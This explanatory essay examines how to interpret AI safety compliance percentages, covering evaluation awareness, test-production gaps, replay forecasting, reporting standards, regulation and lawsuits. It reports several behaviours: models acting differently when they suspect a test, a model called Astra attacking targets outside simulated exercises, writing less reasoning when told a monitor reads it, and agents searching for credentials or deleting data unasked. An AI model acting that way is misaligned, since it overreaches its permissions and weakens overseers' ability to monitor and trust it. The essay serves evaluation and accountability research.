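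OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in comparable real situations. The models were working as agents on long tasks and had to decide how to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests than in production, so the test scores understated their safety.

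Hsu and Arnesen also tried telling the models that they were in a test, which made no significant difference. Giving them a correct description of what the test was measuring raised the success rate substantially, and an incorrect description lowered it. The gap between tests and production was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. For example, a model that thinks a test measures persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in ordinary work.

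This may explain why peralice's single line had such a strong effect on Fable 5.2. The line said that the task was a test and also that the test measured behaviour, which is a strong hint about what the tester wanted. But the two experiments used different models and tasks, so other explanations are possible.

A model may also behave worse because it believes nothing in the test is real. AISI put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, where it sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions left internet access unclear, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted flaws in the simulation. AISI couldn't yet tell how much this influenced Astra's actions. If Astra attacked only when it correctly believed the targets were fake, the results would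 be much weaker evidence about what it would do in the real world.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) discusses evaluation awareness together with external validity (whether a test result holds outside the test). OpenAI uses fixed tests, monitoring of real use and adversarial audits, and explains what each can reveal and where it falls short. Using several methods is sensible, because a model that recognises an artificial test may not recognise a replayed piece of real work.

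Awareness is also hard to measure, because testers often look for it in the model's written reasoning, and a model can recognise a test without writing that down. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could make it write disproportionately less. A low rate of stated awareness may therefore mean only that the model did not write its suspicions down.

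All these results come from tests of agents and alignment. None of them compares how often a model refuses harmful requests when it does and doesn't suspect a test, so they can't be used to correct the invented 98.5 percent. Suspecting a test could plausibly raise or lower the refusal rate. The model may be more careful with a request for a weapon, or it may help because it assumes no real person will use the answer.

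The design of a refusal test probably affects how easily a model recognises it. A blunt request in the sinister wording common in public test sets looks much more like a test than the last turn of a real conversation does. But for many blunt requests, recognising the test may not matter, because the model would refuse anyway. Recognition is likely to matter more for ambiguous requests, where a small change in the model's guess about the user could change its answer. A developer could measure the effect by running the same harmful prompts with and without signs of a test and comparing the scores.

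### Forecasting everyday use

Readers can't work out the rate of violations in everyday use from the invented 98.5 percent unless they also know how often users send prompts like those in the test. Suppose people send the model 10 million messages a day, one in 1,000 resembles a test prompt, and the model never fails on the others. With a failure rate of 1.5 percent on the test-like prompts, the model violates the policy 150 times a day, and 99.9985 percent of all its responses comply. If one message in ten resembles a test prompt, it violates the policy 15,000 times a day, and 99.85 percent of all its responses comply.

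Developers can estimate this share by replaying past conversations with a new model, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues found that the method predicts the direction of large changes better than it predicts exact rates.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used the method to forecast misbehaviour by coding agents. It took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its programming tool, and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol generate a new final turn for each.

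Agent sessions are harder to replay than chat conversations because agents use tools to act on files and other software. OpenAI therefore had another AI model simulate the tools' responses, sometimes by running code in a reconstructed workspace. A monitor then rated any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

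Astra received 34 flags at level 3, 53 percent fewer than Sol's 73. Neither received any at level 4. With so few flags, the size of the improvement is uncertain. If the flagged tasks are independent, a 95 percent interval for the reduction runs from about 30 to 69 percent, so Astra very probably did better than Sol on these tasks, but not necessarily twice as well.

Flags at levels 1 and 2 fell overall, from 19.46 to 13.62 percent of tasks, but flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, became more common.

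OpenAI checked how realistic the simulation was by having Sol choose which of two versions of a task was the original. Sol chose Astra's simulated version 42.6 percent of the time, fairly close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model showed any, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer level 3 flags. Stated awareness is therefore less likely to explain the improvement, although unstated awareness could still have contributed.

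OpenAI treats these results mainly as evidence about risk inside the company, because outside customers use its models differently. The results were also a forecast, and only comparing them with Astra's real work can show how accurate they were.

Even if the figure perfectly predicted compliance in everyday use, readers could still learn almost nothing from it about determined attackers, because attackers make up such a small part of the traffic. If one conversation in 100,000 ended with usable help for a biological weapon and the rest complied with the policy, the compliance rate would be 99.999 percent.

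## What a reader can ask for before trusting a figure

A developer could clear up most doubts about a compliance percentage in about a page of text, and could safely publish nearly all of that page. The questions below are roughly in the order a reader needs them answered.

1. Which system did the developer test? A different system prompt can move a score by several points, and external filters can move it again. An adequate answer would be "the 3 November version, with our consumer app's system prompt and with external filters off".

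2. How many prompts were there, and where did they come from? The number limits how precise the figure can be, and the source largely determines how hard the test is. Zaghouani and colleagues answer both parts well for their Kazakh test. Native speakers wrote 5,717 prompts in the style of children and teenagers, the team removed exact duplicates, and GPT-4o then answered a sample of 1,001 spread across the categories.

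3. What counted as a pass, and who or what decided? The same responses can score ten points higher under a lenient rubric. A developer might say: "Any usable detail is a failure, even after a refusal. An AI model graded every response with our full policy in its instructions."

4. How often is the grader wrong? If it misses half of all violations and raises no false alarms, the model looks twice as safe as it is. "Reviewers rechecked all 30 failures and 300 random passes, cleared 4 of the failures and found 3 missed violations" would be a good answer.

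5. What was the score in each category? An average can hide a serious weakness, and so can the sorting of prompts that fit two categories. Zaghouani and colleagues publish their rules for these. For example, a prompt about self-harm after a family quarrel counts as self-harm, which keeps it out of the milder "family" category.

6. How often did the model refuse harmless requests? Without this, a reader can't tell a careful model from one that refuses almost everything. "It declined 3 of 1,000 harmless questions on the same subjects" is enough.

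7. What attacks did the testers try, and how many attempts did they get? A score on plain requests says little about a persistent attacker. An adequate answer is "automated attackers had ten attempts at each of 200 requests, and got harmful help with 22".

8. Who checked the result, and what could they see? The answer should name the checker, say who paid and say whether the checker could publish freely. In 2025, xAI gave the Future of Life Institute only part of an answer. It said it had commissioned outside testing, but it didn't name the testers.

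Only the answers about the rubric and the attacks need some care. A developer can outline the rubric without revealing its rules for borderline cases, and can describe the type of attack, the number of attempts and the success rate without giving the wording of a working jailbreak. It can give the other six answers without releasing any dangerous prompts or private conversations.

### Between a bare number and a published test

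Counts and category scores are the easiest details to add to a reported percentage. A reader can use the counts to calculate a confidence interval and the category scores to find the weakest category. An outline of the rubric takes little more effort to provide, and a reader can use it to judge whether the score is likely to be strict or generous.

Sample questions reveal more about the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) discusses a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. A reader couldn't tell from the description whether the questions tested factual recall or planning and reasoning. One example would have helped, with the dangerous parts blacked out if necessary. Publishing it would do little to contaminate the other 32 questions.

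A developer that picks its own example may choose an unusually impressive one, so random samples are better. But a few random samples rarely include a failure. If the invented model fails on 1.5 percent of responses, the chance that five random responses include at least one failure is

1 − 0.985⁵ = 7.3 percent

If about 1.5 percent of responses fail, a reader would need about 200 random responses for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. It would be more useful to publish a few ordinary test items and, separately, a few randomly chosen failures, redacted where needed.

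Some material is too sensitive to publish. A developer can still let researchers work with the prompts and responses under controlled conditions, such as in a secure enclave, or let an outside auditor see everything and publish a conclusion, as Anthropic does with METR, subject to redactions. For individual details, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends a simpler arrangement. The developer leaves the detail out of its public report, shows it to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and prints a statement from that body, so readers know who has seen it.

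### Reporting standards

STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of dangerous knowledge in chemistry and biology. These tests measure what a model can do, so a high score is a warning. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and arrived at 28 criteria in six groups:

- the threat the test relates to
- how the developer built and graded the test
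- how the testers drew out the model's best performance
- the results and their uncertainty
- how people or other comparison points score
- how the developer interpreted the results

Many of the criteria would suit a compliance test just as well, including the number of items, a sample item with a response, the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, and whether anyone compared an AI grader with people or other graders. STREAM also has a useful criterion that the eight questions leave out: a developer should say what result would have changed its conclusion, and whether it decided this in advance. For the invented model, the developer could say, "We would have delayed the release if any category had scored below 90 percent."

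The standard has no criterion for over-refusal, since these tests aren't meant to measure refusal. It also covers only the quality of the reporting, so a badly designed test could satisfy every criterion if the developer described it fully.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the auditors. An audit card reports who they are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Throughout, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. A report can get full marks on an item even when the answer is unflattering, for example by saying that nobody reviewed the work and explaining why.

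Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, giving each item from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for how the evaluators were selected and paid. Readers could learn a fair amount about the tests but very little about whether the testers were independent. Some developers have probably improved since then.

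*Evaluation Cards*, from Reuel and colleagues, covers a test from design and preparation, through the run itself, to publication and upkeep. Its most useful idea for a compliance percentage is that every score should be traceable to what produced it. For example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" is accuracy on the advanced part of a test called MATH-500, within a collection from Artificial Analysis. The invented figure of 98.5 percent gives only the overall compliance score. A path for one part of it might run from that score to the test of single harmful requests, then to the self-harm prompts, and finally to the share of responses that passed.

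The accompanying online tool flags missing settings, gaps in documentation, and differences that make scores hard to compare. It also shows whether the developer or an outsider reported a score, and has separate views for researchers and policy readers. Reuel and colleagues designed the cards to be useful even when partly empty, which matters because the median benchmark in their collection had only 10.7 percent of its documentation fields filled.

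### The 98.5 percent announcement, rewritten

With answers to the eight questions, the invented developer could have written this:

> In November 2026 we tested version 1.0 of our model with our consumer app's system prompt and without external filters. Our policy staff wrote 2,000 plain harmful requests, 200 in each of ten categories, and we kept them out of training. An AI grader passed 1,970 of the responses, or 98.5 percent (95 percent interval: 97.9 to 98.9). Partial help counted as a failure. The lowest category score was 94 percent, for self-harm. An outside laboratory, which we paid a fixed fee, rechecked all 30 failures and 300 random passes. It judged 4 of the failures to be compliant and 3 of the passes to be violations, so we estimate true compliance at about 97.7 percent. The model declined 3 of 1,000 harmless requests on the same subjects. In a separate test, automated attackers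 with ten attempts per request got harmful help with 22 of 200 requests. We have not estimated how often violations occur in everyday use.

The 97.7 percent figure accounts for both the 26 confirmed failures and the violations that the grader probably missed. The laboratory found violations in 1 percent of the passes it checked, which suggests about 20 among all 1,970 passes. That makes roughly 46 violations in 2,000 responses, of which the grader caught only about 57 percent.

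The estimate is rough because it depends on only three missed violations. The real number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 57, which puts true compliance between about 96 and 98 percent, below the 98.5 percent originally announced. The narrower interval around 98.5 percent accounts only for chance in which prompts were tested, not for missed violations.

This version supports the limited claim that, on plain harmful requests like these, the model in the consumer app follows its developer's policy about 98 percent of the time, even without the filters. A school would notice the 94 percent for self-harm, where the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 90 to 96.5 percent because the test used 200 prompts. A bank building its own chatbot would notice that nobody had tested the model with the bank's instructions. Anyone worried about determined attackers would look at the 11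 percent of requests that succeeded within ten attempts.

If there is room for only one sentence, the developer could write, "In our app, the model followed our safety policy on about 98 percent of 2,000 plain harmful requests," and put the remaining details in the system card. Neither version would help someone build a weapon or identify a user.

### A real system card, marked

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to mark three reports from spring 2025, including OpenAI's system card for o3. For most tests, two of the researchers marked the reporting separately. All three researchers then settled disagreements and invited the companies to object. Their marks cover tests of biological and chemical knowledge, not compliance tests, but a reader has to ask many of the same questions about both.

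The table below shows some of what they found in the o3 card. Most rows concern a virology test in which the model has to spot what went wrong in a laboratory procedure.

| What a reader might ask | What OpenAI reported | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| What form did the virology test take? | Multiple choice, with one correct answer to select | Answered |
| How do people score on it? | Human scores for comparison | Answered |
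| Did OpenAI explain the effect of using a different format? | Clearly for another test, ProtocolQA, but not for virology | Partly answered |
| How much of the virology score could be luck? | No labelled confidence interval | Omitted |
| What does a question look like? | No example | Omitted |
| How did testers draw out the model's best performance? | Too little detail to meet STREAM's minimum | Omitted |
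| What result would have changed the conclusion? | No specific condition | Omitted |

OpenAI met or partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. It published the card before STREAM existed, so it couldn't have followed the standard. The other two reports, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had no example questions either.

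The gap in the third row made o3 seem no more capable than the older o1, because both scored 59 percent on the one-answer version of the virology test. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35. The easier format had probably hidden an improvement in a potentially dangerous ability. In fairness to OpenAI, SecureBio recommended the harder version only after the o3 card came out.

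More recent cards include good answers to some of the eight questions about compliance. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 gives the configuration, error margins and an over-refusal rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card gives scores by category but omits the number of prompts in its extremism and gore tests.

### What the law requires

California's frontier AI law, often called SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. Section 22757.12 of the state's *Business and Professions Code* requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report with each new one. Most of the required contents are basic, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

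The law therefore directly addresses only one of the eight questions, who checked the result, and only for catastrophic risk. The section does not require a developer to publish the number of prompts, the grader's error rate or the over-refusal rate. If a developer redacts something, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

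The section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The ban probably wouldn't cover a compliance percentage that mostly concerns harassment and self-harm, but it might well cover one that a developer used to argue that its model posed little risk of a biological attack.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company can turn its own promises into legal duties. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports an early dispute over this requirement. In its framework, OpenAI promised to put each new model in a risk tier for four dangers, including loss of human control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6, its preview version and GPT-6 Astra without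 publishing any tiers. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it has complied. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. A developer that promised in its framework to report grader accuracy for its tests of catastrophic risk would presumably be bound by that too, but the prospect of being bound gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

New York and Illinois have also passed transparency laws for frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws may not last, because a draft bill in the US Senate would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, September 2026).

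The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires much more detail, but most of it goes to the regulator. Companies that sign its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. The report must include the system prompt, the topics the model should refuse, and how the company ran and scored each relevant test. It must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Companies may redact this report only where national security law requires it.

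A company could answer most of the eight questions to the AI Office's satisfaction and still tell its customers almost nothing about the answers. Signatories publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary needs to include only "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards.

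*Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that signing the code is voluntary and that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

General consumer law may matter more for a bare percentage than any of these AI rules. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in state court. They accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults, according to the Associated Press report *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people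 to harm themselves or others, and Arizona that it sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents.

Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks adequately. They want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. OpenAI says it has built in protections for younger users, including parental controls and break reminders, and will keep improving them.

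No court has tested these allegations, and neither news report mentions a compliance percentage. But if the states' argument succeeds, it could apply to such figures. A company that advertised 98.5 percent compliance while knowing that its model did badly on self-harm might have to explain why it left that out. Neely (2026), a former lawyer, already treats safety marketing as a legal risk in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*. That seems a sensible warning to companies, but the law isn't settled yet.

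### What different readers should ask

A parent who doesn't have time to ask all eight questions could ask just whether the developer tested the app their child uses, and how it scored on self-harm and sexual content. If the developer publishes neither, an outside tester's results on those subjects are a better guide than the overall figure.

A company buying access to a model has more leverage because it can ask for the answers in confidence before signing a contract. It should press hardest for the configuration, the over-refusal rate and results in the categories that matter to its business. It can also run its own test with its own system prompt and filters in place. A few hundred prompts written for its product may be more informative than thousands written for another product.

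For a journalist on deadline, the most useful things to ask a press office are how many prompts the test used, what counted as a failure, what the lowest category score was, and how the previous model did on the same test. If the company declines to answer, that belongs in the story.

A regulator can demand what other readers can't, including the prompts, the graded responses and the model without its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues recommend that government agencies get access to models as they are before developers add safeguards, and their 2025 results suggest why. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both complied with few of the dangerous chemistry requests, but o1 scored 70 to 75 percent on a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge and Gemini only 45 percent. A regulator who saw only the compliance results might have treated the two models as equally risky, although o1 would probably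 have been more useful to an attacker who got past its safeguards.

When a developer answers none of the questions, readers can still accurately describe the figure as the developer's statement about its own test: "The company says its model passed 98.5 percent of a safety test that it designed and ran itself and has not published." It would be wrong to write that the model "is 98.5 percent safe" or "refuses 98.5 percent of harmful requests", since the test may have counted many responses that weren't refusals as passes. It would also be wrong to imply that the company is hiding a bad result, because a developer with an excellent test might publish only the number too.
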